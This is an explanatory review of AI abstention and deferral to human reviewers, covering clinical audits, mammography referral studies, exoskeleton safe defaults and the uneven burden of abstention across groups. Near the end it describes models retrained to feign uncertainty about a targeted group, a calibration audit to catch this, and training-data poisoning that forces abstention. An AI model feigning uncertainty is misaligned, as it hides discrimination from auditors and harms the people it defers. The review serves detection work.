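Chatrath and colleagues applied READY to 16 systems and 750 audits of patient records. In one type of audit, the agent must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It finds the relevant blood tests, applies a clinical standard and returns a verdict with a stated confidence. The policy then either accepts the verdict or sends it to a clinician.

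Two of the four possible verdicts are forms of "I don't know", one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity. An agent can therefore be correct and confident that the record doesn't settle the question, in which case nobody needs to review the audit. Escalation depends on doubt about the verdict, whether or not that verdict is an abstention.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, likely because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better indicator of its mistakes. In 1,000 audits, an organisation that chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would send clinicians 96 more cases than one that chose Sonnet 5.

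## Does passing uncertain cases to people make decisions safer?

Passing a case to a person exchanges the system's chance of error for the person's. Suppose the invented skin clinic declines all 120 difficult photographs, so the system makes only its 18 errors on the 880 ordinary ones. If reviewers misclassify a share r of the declined photographs, the expected number of errors is

18 + 120r

Deferring cases to people reduces errors only if people err less often on the declined cases than the system would have. Without abstention, the system makes 75 errors, 57 of them on the 120 photographs it would otherwise decline. If people judge those 120 instead, total errors fall to 42 when they get 20% wrong and rise to 78 when they get 50% wrong. The break-even point is 47.5%, the system's own error rate on those photographs.

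A dermatologist's general error rate doesn't show whether the clinic meets this condition, because the photographs the classifier declines are harder to diagnose than average. A dermatologist who misreads 5% of ordinary photographs might misread 40% of the ambiguous ones, unless they can also examine the patient or order a biopsy.

The clinic may also be deferring some cases that it shouldn't, even if reviewers do well on average. If reviewers err on 45% of the ambiguous photographs and 10% of the other declined ones, their average error rate is about 30%, and total errors fall to about 55. But the system errs on only 40% of the ambiguous photographs, so letting it answer those would reduce the total to 51.

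### Simulations on past records

Breast screening is a good setting for testing deferral because programmes record what radiologists decided and which women turned out to have cancer. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference discusses it if either finds it suspicious. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated decision referral, in which the AI classifies mammograms that score below a lower threshold as normal and those that score above an upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decides the cases in between.

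The table shows results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

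The AI was worse than a radiologist overall but better on the cases where it was confident, so letting it decide those cases and passing the rest to a radiologist worked better than using either alone. The AI also correctly cleared 63% of the examinations without a radiologist.

These gains depend on the assumptions of the simulation. For confident cases, Leibig and colleagues used the AI's classification as the final decision, even when it was wrong. For the others, they used the radiologist's decision from the original records, which assumes that radiologists would have decided the same way if they had known an AI had passed on the case. The records contained only cancers that screening had found, so the 87.2% is a share of those and leaves out cancers that both readers missed. Vara, the company developing the system, funded the study.

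*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents a more general method, CoDoC. It works with any diagnostic AI that gives a confidence score, and uses past cases to learn the scores at which clinicians do better than the AI. Suppose the AI would classify cases with a certain score as cancer. Deferring then changes the outcome only when the clinician disagrees. If clinicians disagreed in 40 of 100 past cases with that score, and 38 of those 40 women were healthy, deferring would prevent 38 false alarms and miss two cancers. Deferring would be worthwhile if one missed cancer were judged less harmful than 19 false alarms. CoDoC has a setting for this trade-off, and it smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores because there may be few cancers to learn from.

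Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. British double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC selected the cases for double reading, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, and human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. They reported 25% fewer false positives, though these specificities imply a reduction of about 20%.

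Another setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%, or about 14 more cancers found and about 250 more false alarms in this test. The researchers count specificity as maintained because their statistical test allowed it to fall by up to five percentage points, a generous margin when most of the women screened are healthy.

CoDoC also helped with an AI that was much weaker than the radiologists. On a set of American mammograms, specificity was 70.0% for the AI alone, 84.5% for radiologists and 90.9% for the two combined. The combination had the same sensitivity as the radiologists. However, the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

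Dvijotham and colleagues tested deferral with five commercial AI systems for detecting tuberculosis, using chest X-rays from Dhaka. All five systems were better than the radiologists. Deferral raised the specificity of three by 1.7 to 5.0 points at similar sensitivity, but gave no clear gain for the two strongest. To see whether a better rule would help, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test data and defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this advantage, it hardly improved on those two systems, because their confidence scores couldn't be used to identify enough cases in which radiologists would have done better.

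The amount of work that deferral saves also varies. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a system for staging liver fibrosis reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. By contrast, *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* reports that two algorithms had to defer 49% and 54% of patients to raise a diagnostic network's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.70 to 0.82.

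### Decision referral in live use

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a later version of Vara's system in use. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The system marked some examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. If it rated an examination highly suspicious, it raised an alert only after the radiologist had read the examination and seen nothing wrong. It did not classify uncertain cases.

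Screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without it.

PRAIM was not randomized, though. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some used it to read the examinations marked normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan and reweight the data to correct for this. Before the correction, the AI group had a detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000 against 6.0, and a clearly higher recall rate of 44.5 against 38.4. The result that AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the correction, though it remained under several alternative analyses.

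PRAIM also shows that radiologists often reject confident AI calls, which the earlier simulation had assumed they would accept. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. When the study was published, nobody knew how many cancers were among the rejected alerts. Radiologists also caught 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had marked normal, which was possible only because they still read every examination.

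To estimate the effect of full automation, the researchers recalculated the results as if nobody had read the examinations marked normal. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate was 15.0% lower. They report a 56.7% reduction in workload, measured in readings rather than hours. Radiologists averaged 39 seconds on an examination marked normal and 67 seconds on any other, so the normal ones took up only about 43% of their reading time.

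Finding more cancers does not necessarily improve women's health. About 60% of the additional cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, so treating it can harm a woman without benefiting her. Eisemann and colleagues say that two to three years of follow-up are needed to learn whether the extra detections prevent later cancers.

### What to tell the reviewer

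An abstention gives the reviewer information about the case, even if the system shows no prediction. In PRAIM, for example, radiologists could tell from a missing "normal" mark that the AI had not been able to clear the examination. Simulations assume that reviewers ignore this information.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this assumption with data from wildlife conservation. The researchers varied whether people saw the AI's prediction and whether they knew that the system had deferred the case to them. What people were shown significantly changed their accuracy, so the same deferral rule can produce different results depending on what the reviewer sees. Showing the prediction seems particularly risky on deferred cases, since the reviewer may follow it where the system has rated it unreliable.

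*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic, 2025) compared clinicians' decisions without AI, with AI that always answered, and with AI that could abstain. Inaccurate AI made the clinicians' decisions worse, and hiding potentially harmful predictions partly offset this. But when clinicians learned that the AI had abstained, they missed significantly more conditions than they did without AI, and so undertreated patients. The effect was strongest among those who hadn't used AI in their practice before.

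Clinicians may have taken the abstention to mean that the AI had found nothing. If so, better wording or training might help, but this study doesn't show which message would work.

Accuracy can hide such a change. Suppose the skin clinic's reviewers would normally make 24 errors on the declined photographs: 6 missed melanomas and 18 false alarms. If a missed melanoma is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the total harm is 78. If the message "AI abstained" changes this to 10 missed melanomas and 12 false alarms, accuracy improves because reviewers make 22 errors instead of 24, but the total harm rises to 112.

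### A trial that could settle the question

The MASAI trial, which Eisemann and colleagues summarize, is the only randomized trial in this group of breast-screening studies. AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. In early results, 20% more cancers were detected (confidence interval about 0% to 50%), and the recall rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the trial couldn't test whether AI should decide confident cases alone.

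A trial of deferral would need three randomly assigned groups:

- In one, radiologists read every mammogram without AI.
- In another, they read every mammogram with an AI prediction for each.
- In the last, the AI decides confident cases and passes the others to radiologists.

With only the first and last groups, researchers couldn't separate the benefit of abstaining from the benefit of having AI at all. They could also randomly vary the message that accompanies a deferred case to find out whether the message causes more missed cancers.

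The main outcomes should be interval cancers, which appear between screenings, and cancers found at an advanced stage. Researchers would have to follow the women the AI cleared as closely as the others, because no radiologist would have looked at their mammograms. They would also need to measure false alarms, unnecessary treatment and reading time.

If 2 in 1,000 women normally develop an interval cancer and deferral reduced this to 1.6, such a trial would need about 176,000 women per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is close to the size of PRAIM's control group.

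### Asking a person for one finding

A system can also pass only part of a decision to a person. Joren and colleagues (2024) call one such design conceptual safeguards. Like the restaurant-review classifier of Mukherjee and colleagues, the system computes its answer from findings that people can understand. If a finding is uncertain, a person confirms or corrects it before the system answers.

Suppose a classifier gives a mole a 95% probability of being melanoma if it has several colours and 5% if it has one. The photograph is poorly lit, and the system gives each possibility a 50% chance. The overall probability of melanoma is then

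0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

so the system would have to abstain. If a nurse looks at the mole and reports several colours, the probability rises to 95% and the system can answer. The clinic saves a dermatologist's time, and the nurse only has to answer a question that needs little training.

The system should ask only about findings that could change its answer. If the mole's border is also unclear, but the probability of melanoma would be 48% with a smooth border and 52% with an irregular one, asking about the border would waste the nurse's time.

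The condition for a gain also applies to the finding. If the nurse is wrong about the colours 10% of the time, the answer "melanoma" has an error rate of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14% rather than 5%. A clinic that requires 90% confidence would therefore still have to refer the patient to a dermatologist.

In the restaurant-review tests, correcting a few uncertain attributes raised accuracy considerably, which gives some support for asking people about single findings. But those corrections came from existing labels, so they were right by definition. Answers about single findings also can't fix a mistake in how the system combines them. If a patient has a disease that the classifier doesn't know, the nurse may describe the colours correctly and the system will still choose between melanoma and mole. A dermatologist reviewing the whole case would have a chance to notice that it is neither.

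### When there is no time to ask

A self-driving car approaching a pedestrian can't wait for a human reviewer, so the system needs a safe default, meaning an action with tolerable consequences whatever the right answer was. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues call a withheld answer an omission and require the system around the classifier to have a response ready for it.

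The response to an abstention depends on the setting. A car that can't read a road sign can check its position against GPS data or alert the driver, and one that may have missed a pedestrian can brake. Railway equipment often exchanges signals at regular intervals, so a component can go into a safe stopped state if signals are repeatedly missing. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its other systems have to keep it flying without the answer.

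Zoppi and colleagues describe five ways to build a classifier that omits suspect answers.

| Design | When it withholds an answer |
|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | The classifier's built-in trust score is too low |
| Watchdog timer | The classifier responds unusually fast or slowly |
| Input processor | The input looks damaged, unfamiliar or malicious |
| Output processor | The top probability is too low or the entropy too high |
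| Safety wrapper | Checks of the input, the output and, where accessible, the classifier's internal workings raise suspicion |

The input processor is the separate filter described earlier, and the output processor is an ordinary confidence threshold. A watchdog timer works with any classifier and adds almost no computation, but it catches only faults that affect timing. A safety wrapper can use the most information but takes more work to design and tune.

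To measure these designs, Zoppi and colleagues split the omission rate φ into φₘ, the share of all inputs on which the system withholds a wrong answer, and φ_c, the share on which it withholds a right one. If the safe default costs d times as much as an error, omitting answers reduces the total cost when

φₘ / φ > d

This is the condition for human reviewers with the cost of the default in place of the reviewers' error rate.

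The share of withheld answers that would have been wrong varied greatly across tests. On a set of network-traffic records, a safety wrapper cut a classifier's error rate from 12.33% to 2.25% by withholding 24.45% of its answers. Only 41% of those answers would have been wrong, so the wrapper was worthwhile only if the default action did less than 41% as much harm as an error. Briefly blocking a connection might meet that condition, but emergency braking on a motorway with traffic close behind might not.

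On MetroPT, a set of control-system records, an input processor reduced errors from 12.57% to 0.13%, and more than 99% of the withheld answers would have been wrong. These results probably overstate what developers can expect in use, because the input processor was an ordinary two-class classifier for known and unknown inputs, which normally needs training examples of both.

Fixed thresholds were also unreliable in these tests. With a minimum probability of 0.8, the same kind of classifier withheld 62% of its answers on the network records and 6% on MetroPT. Unless developers set the threshold separately for each setting, a system that brakes or shuts down whenever its classifier abstains could be unusable in one and poorly protected in another.

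### An exoskeleton that switches itself off

In *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*, Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025) tested a safe default on people wearing an ankle exoskeleton, a motorized boot that helps the wearer push off the ground. The controller estimates how far the wearer is through a step and times the push accordingly. If the wearer jumps or sits down, the estimate may be meaningless, and a push while the foot is in the air could cause a fall. The researchers therefore made the motors disengage during unfamiliar movements, leaving the ankle free to move.

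The researchers trained seven networks to estimate the phase of a step, using sensor data from nine people walking and jogging on a treadmill. As in other ensembles, disagreement is treated as a sign of uncertainty, so the system abstains when the variance of the networks' estimates exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the variances on the training data. This required no examples of unfamiliar movement, although they used some to compare designs.

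An autoencoder did worse, probably because many of the unfamiliar activities were standing or sitting still, and it could copy those simple signals accurately. The researchers measured distances between its compressed representations instead, but this worked much worse on new people and activities than it had during development.

Three new users then wore the device on an outdoor course with ramps, stairs, benches and kerbs. Observers from outside the research team watched videos and marked when each person was walking or jogging. The exoskeleton assisted during 90.1% of this familiar movement and switched off during about 84% of everything else. (The paper defines the 90.1% as the share of unfamiliar movement detected, but leaving out the stairs, which count as unfamiliar, doesn't change it, so it must refer to familiar movement.)

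The device did worst on a set of low, wide stairs, where its accuracy was 71.1% and the sensor readings probably resembled those from a ramp. On steeper, standard stairs, accuracy was 88.9%. Tourk and colleagues argue that assistance on stairs is less dangerous than assistance during a jump, because climbing stairs is similar enough to walking for the push to be useful. The device was better at detecting more distinct movements, including jumping and hanging with the feet off the ground.

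The device also switched off too often. Its threshold should have interrupted assistance during only 0.5% of familiar movement, but outdoors the device withheld assistance during almost 10% of it. The researchers had set the threshold on the networks' training data, and the new users, the terrain and the changes between activities all differed from those data. Within half a second of a change of activity, the device assisted during only about half of the familiar movement, partly because it bases each decision on the last second of sensor data.

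These interruptions matter because users trust an exoskeleton less if assistance unexpectedly disappears on 2% to 5% of steps, according to earlier research that Tourk and colleagues cite. The outdoor test measured only whether the device switched at the right times. To find out whether switching off makes it safer, researchers would have to count stumbles and falls with and without this feature. They would need to include people who need the device to walk, because a sudden loss of assistance could itself make them fall.

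## Who bears the cost of declined cases?

Deferral can reduce total errors and still leave some people worse off. In a hypothetical example, a system decides applications from 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and its operator then lets it abstain when its confidence is low.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors without abstention | 90 | 30 | 120 |
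| Accuracy without abstention | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| People who get an answer | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| Errors among those answers | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 97% | 65% | 95.5% |
| Right answers withheld | 34 | 44 | 78 |

Average accuracy improves a lot, but accuracy on group B's answered cases falls from 70% to 65%, and 60 of its 100 members get no answer. The system would have answered 44 of those 60 correctly (73%), so within group B it would be more accurate on the cases it declines than on those it answers. Although group B is only a tenth of the population, it loses more correct answers than group A.

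### Five data sets with misleading shortcuts

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real classifiers. They chose five data sets in which networks tend to rely on a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies a label without determining it. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients who have no tube, and these patients matter most because they may not have been diagnosed yet.

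The researchers divided each data set into groups by label and shortcut, and used the softmax response to decide when the classifiers should abstain. The classifiers had no information about which group a case belonged to. The last column shows how accuracy in the worst group changed as the classifiers answered fewer cases.

| Data set | Task | Shortcut | Worst group | Accuracy in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
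| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Fluid but no device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | Unrelated pairs with a negation | Rises slowly |

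Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but on CelebA, the more confident the network was about a blond man, the more likely it was to be wrong. Blond men made up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. On MultiNLI, every group gained, but the worst group gained less. When the system went from answering everything to answering half, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

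To measure how unevenly abstention helps, Jones and colleagues compared each system with a group-agnostic reference. This hypothetical rule keeps as many right and wrong answers as the system does, but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the invented example, it would keep 802 of the 880 right answers and 38 of the 120 wrong ones. Group B would get answers in about 73 cases with 87% accuracy, instead of 40 cases with 65% accuracy. The real systems also did substantially worse than this reference on their worst groups.

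### Why confidence can fail a group

The explanation lies in what Jones and colleagues call the margin. Here it means the system's confidence, with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. With a threshold τ, the system is right on cases with margins of at least τ, wrong on those at −τ or below, and abstains in between. If F(m) is the share of cases with margins up to m, then

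accuracy = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ))

Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The system is right on 84% of the group's cases when it has no threshold, and on 96% of the cases it answers when τ = 1. If another group's curve has the same width but a mean of −0.25, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%, because it removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves and many other symmetric shapes, raising the threshold steadily increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if accuracy starts below 50%.

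Group B's accuracy starts at 70%, so a symmetric bell curve can't explain why it falls. The curve would need an extra tail of confident errors. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device had such lopsided curves, and their accuracy started above 50%, rose at first and then fell.

A group can also fall further behind even as its accuracy improves. The worst group can match the group-agnostic reference when abstention begins only if the ratio of its share of borderline cases to the other groups' share is at least as large as the ratio of their error rates. Group B's error rate is three times group A's, so the system would have to decline B's members at least three times as often as A's. If it declined both groups equally often, B's accuracy would improve too little to match the reference.

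The remedy that worked was to first train a classifier with more even accuracy across groups. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average over everyone. The resulting networks had much more similar accuracies across groups before any abstention. As they answered fewer cases, their worst-group accuracy rose at close to the reference rate, with small gaps on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Equal accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this, because the outcome depends on the whole margin curve, but group DRO also made the groups' curves more similar. Group DRO requires group labels during training, which developers often lack.

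### Unequal coverage and unequal outcomes

Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage to later work. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured the gap in coverage between groups in three models that classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". They set one threshold for all groups, aiming to answer 80% of images, and subtracted the coverage of the group with the lowest coverage from the overall coverage.

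On Waterbirds, using the gap between the two largest logits (the usual meaning of "margin") left coverage of the least-answered group 13 to 22 percentage points behind. Using the largest logit instead cut this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but added 1.5 to 2.3 errors per 100 answers overall. The same change worked badly on NICO++, a set of everyday objects in six settings. It made coverage more even for two of the three models but raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points for all three.

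Sahoo and colleagues add a useful test for such remedies, which is whether they do better than mixing random noise into the score. Noise also evens out coverage, because it is unrelated to group, but it makes the score worse at detecting errors. The largest logit passed this test on Waterbirds but failed it for one model on NICO++. The groups in both data sets are image backgrounds, and the researchers warn against reading the results as evidence about people.

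When a classifier makes predictions about people, its abstention rate can be similar across one characteristic, such as gender, and differ across another, such as age. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict pupils' performance on an education platform. The models abstained on 20% of cases overall and on 19–22% in each gender category, but the rate rose from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper does not count this as unfair, because no group had more abstentions than the difficulty of its cases would explain. That is a reasonable defence of the score, but older pupils still get fewer predictions. A separate threshold for each year group would equalise the rates, which the paper leaves to future work.

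Abstention also does not even out who gets a favourable result. In *FairlyUncertain*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) compared several ways of abstaining on standard fairness data sets. One measure was the statistical-parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of favourable predictions. On US income data, the best abstaining method lowered the error rate from 22% to 18% by declining 17% of cases, but the parity gap stayed about the same, at 0.19 compared with 0.18. A method designed to close the gap reduced it to 0.03 without abstaining, with an error rate of 23%. Across the data sets, abstaining changed the gap as unpredictably as declining people at random.

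This doesn't show that abstaining is unfair, because even a perfectly accurate classifier will have a parity gap if the true outcomes differ between groups. But an operator who wants more equal outcomes can't expect to get them from a confidence threshold.

### Who waits, and who gets nothing

Suppose the system in the invented example immediately decides the cases it answers, while declined cases take ten days. Members of group A then wait 1.1 days on average, and members of group B wait 6. During the wait, a loan applicant may lose a purchase or turn to a more expensive lender, a benefit claimant may have no money for rent, and a patient's condition may worsen. If no reviewer is available, declining a claim has the same effect as rejecting it.

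The operator chooses the threshold but doesn't bear these costs. Suppose an operator counts only its reviewers' time and sets the cost of abstaining at 0.1 times the cost of an error. Under Chow's rule, the system then answers only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. If the applicant's wait adds another 0.2, the full cost is 0.3, and the system should answer whenever it is at least 70% likely to be right.

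*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines who would bear the burden of abstention in consumer credit and criminal sentencing. Lenders have thinner and noisier records on groups they served poorly in the past, so a model is more often uncertain about applicants from those groups. These applicants then face manual review, longer processing and loan officers' differing habits, while an equally creditworthy applicant from a well-documented group gets a fast and consistent decision. In sentencing, a judge would decide the uncertain cases without the model, which could help or harm the defendant depending on the judge. These are legal and practical arguments about hypothetical systems, and the researchers didn't measure delays.

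They argue that such a threshold could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. The law covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are a proportionate way of reaching a legitimate aim. Reducing errors is a legitimate aim, but the operator would have to show that abstaining achieves it and that less discriminatory alternatives would not. The alternatives include recalibrating the model, setting a separate threshold for each group, and "selective friction", in which the decision-maker sees the uncertain prediction with a warning attached.

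Friction keeps everyone in the same process, which is a legal advantage, but it may not lead to better decisions. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova and co-authors in which most human overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. Showing a wrong prediction can also mislead the decision-maker, as Jabbour and colleagues found with clinicians.

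### Would forced answers be better?

Defenders of abstention can reply that a system that must always answer harms the same groups through its mistakes. In the example, group B gets 30 wrong answers without abstention. If reviewers misjudge 10% of the declined cases in both groups, group B's total falls to 20, with 14 errors by the system and 6 by reviewers, even though accuracy on the group's answered cases has also fallen.

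Theory also supports this reply. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), Schreuder and Chzhen showed in 2021 that a classifier forced to decide every case can't always satisfy some fairness criteria. One is equalised odds, which requires every group to have the same true and false positive rates.

The reply holds only if someone competent reviews the declined cases soon. Abstention reduces group B's errors as long as reviewers misjudge less than 27% of its declined cases. With no review, the number of B's members who get a right answer drops from 70 to 26. Even good review can widen the relative difference between groups. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the overall error rate falls from 10% to 3.8% in group A and from 30% to 20% in group B, so B's rate goes from three times A's to about five times. Members of B also wait more than five times as long on average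 as members of A.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* proposes a way to give small groups more answers. When there is too little data on a subgroup, the system relies on the larger groups its members belong to, and it abstains only if a statistical test finds no consistent prediction. This avoids declining cases merely because a subgroup is small, but it could misjudge a subgroup that differs from the larger groups.

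### Feigned uncertainty

The discussion so far assumes that the stated reasons for abstaining are the real ones. Rabanser and Papernot warn of "strategic abstention", in which an institution deliberately defers people it would rather not serve. A lender could label unwanted applicants "uncertain" and send them into a long review that many would abandon, so regulators would see few outright rejections.

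Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, showed that this is technically feasible by retraining models to report low confidence about a chosen kind of person while still predicting the right label. In a test on loan data, they targeted borrowers under 35 with low credit scores who wanted money for home improvements, about 2% of cases. Accuracy hardly changed, either for this group (93.6% before, 93.7% after) or overall, so an audit of accuracy alone would miss the manipulation.

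It does leave a trace in calibration, because the model is right far more often about these people than its stated confidence implies. The proposed audit looks for that mismatch:

1. The operator commits to one model in cryptographic form, so that it can't substitute another during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers, and the model processes them.
3. The audit sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers.
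4. The auditor learns only whether every bin is within a tolerance set in advance.

Throughout, the operator supplies zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. These proofs keep the model secret and prevent the operator from making up its confidence scores.

Checking each bin matters because the targeted group may be small. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference cases have a feigned confidence of 60%, although the model is right on 19 of them. If the same bin contains 40 cases with honest confidence scores, 24 of them right, its accuracy is 43/60, or 72%, which is 12 points above the stated confidence. Averaged over all 1,000 cases, the mismatch is only 0.7 points and easy to overlook.

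The audit doesn't work if the reference cases include too few of the people affected, and detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed those people's cases. A calibration error can also have an innocent cause, so failing the audit is a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. The audit can also be slow. It took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For a model that judges age from photographs of faces, it was estimated to take 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000.

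More importantly, the audit tests only whether the uncertainty is genuine. If a lender never collects enough data about applicants it doesn't want, its model will be genuinely uncertain about them and could pass the audit. The audit also doesn't cover what happens in the review queue.

Outsiders can abuse abstention too. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) studies systems that abstain unless they can guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter the answer. Attackers who had tampered with the training data could consistently make such systems abstain. The paper concludes that the fallback must be able to handle the full load of cases. If people provide the fallback, a flooded queue would do the most harm to groups that already depend on human review.

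### Figures to report for each group

Operators should publish coverage, error rate and waiting time for each group, because a good result on one can hide a bad result on another. A group may have a low error rate only because the system declines most of its members' cases, or high coverage because the system answers even when it is uncertain. Operators should also report the error rate both for the system's own answers and for final decisions after review, since abstention can raise the first while lowering the second.

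Accuracy figures for small groups also need a margin of error. The 65% accuracy for group B comes from 40 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%, so the fall from 70% could be due to chance. Sahoo and colleagues give such intervals and withhold a group's error rate when the system has answered fewer than 25 of that group's cases. An operator with a group that small would have to pool several months of decisions to report a rate.

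The operator should measure waiting time from the application to the final decision. It should also count people who give up before then, because a lender that wears applicants down with reviews would otherwise report short waits and few rejections.
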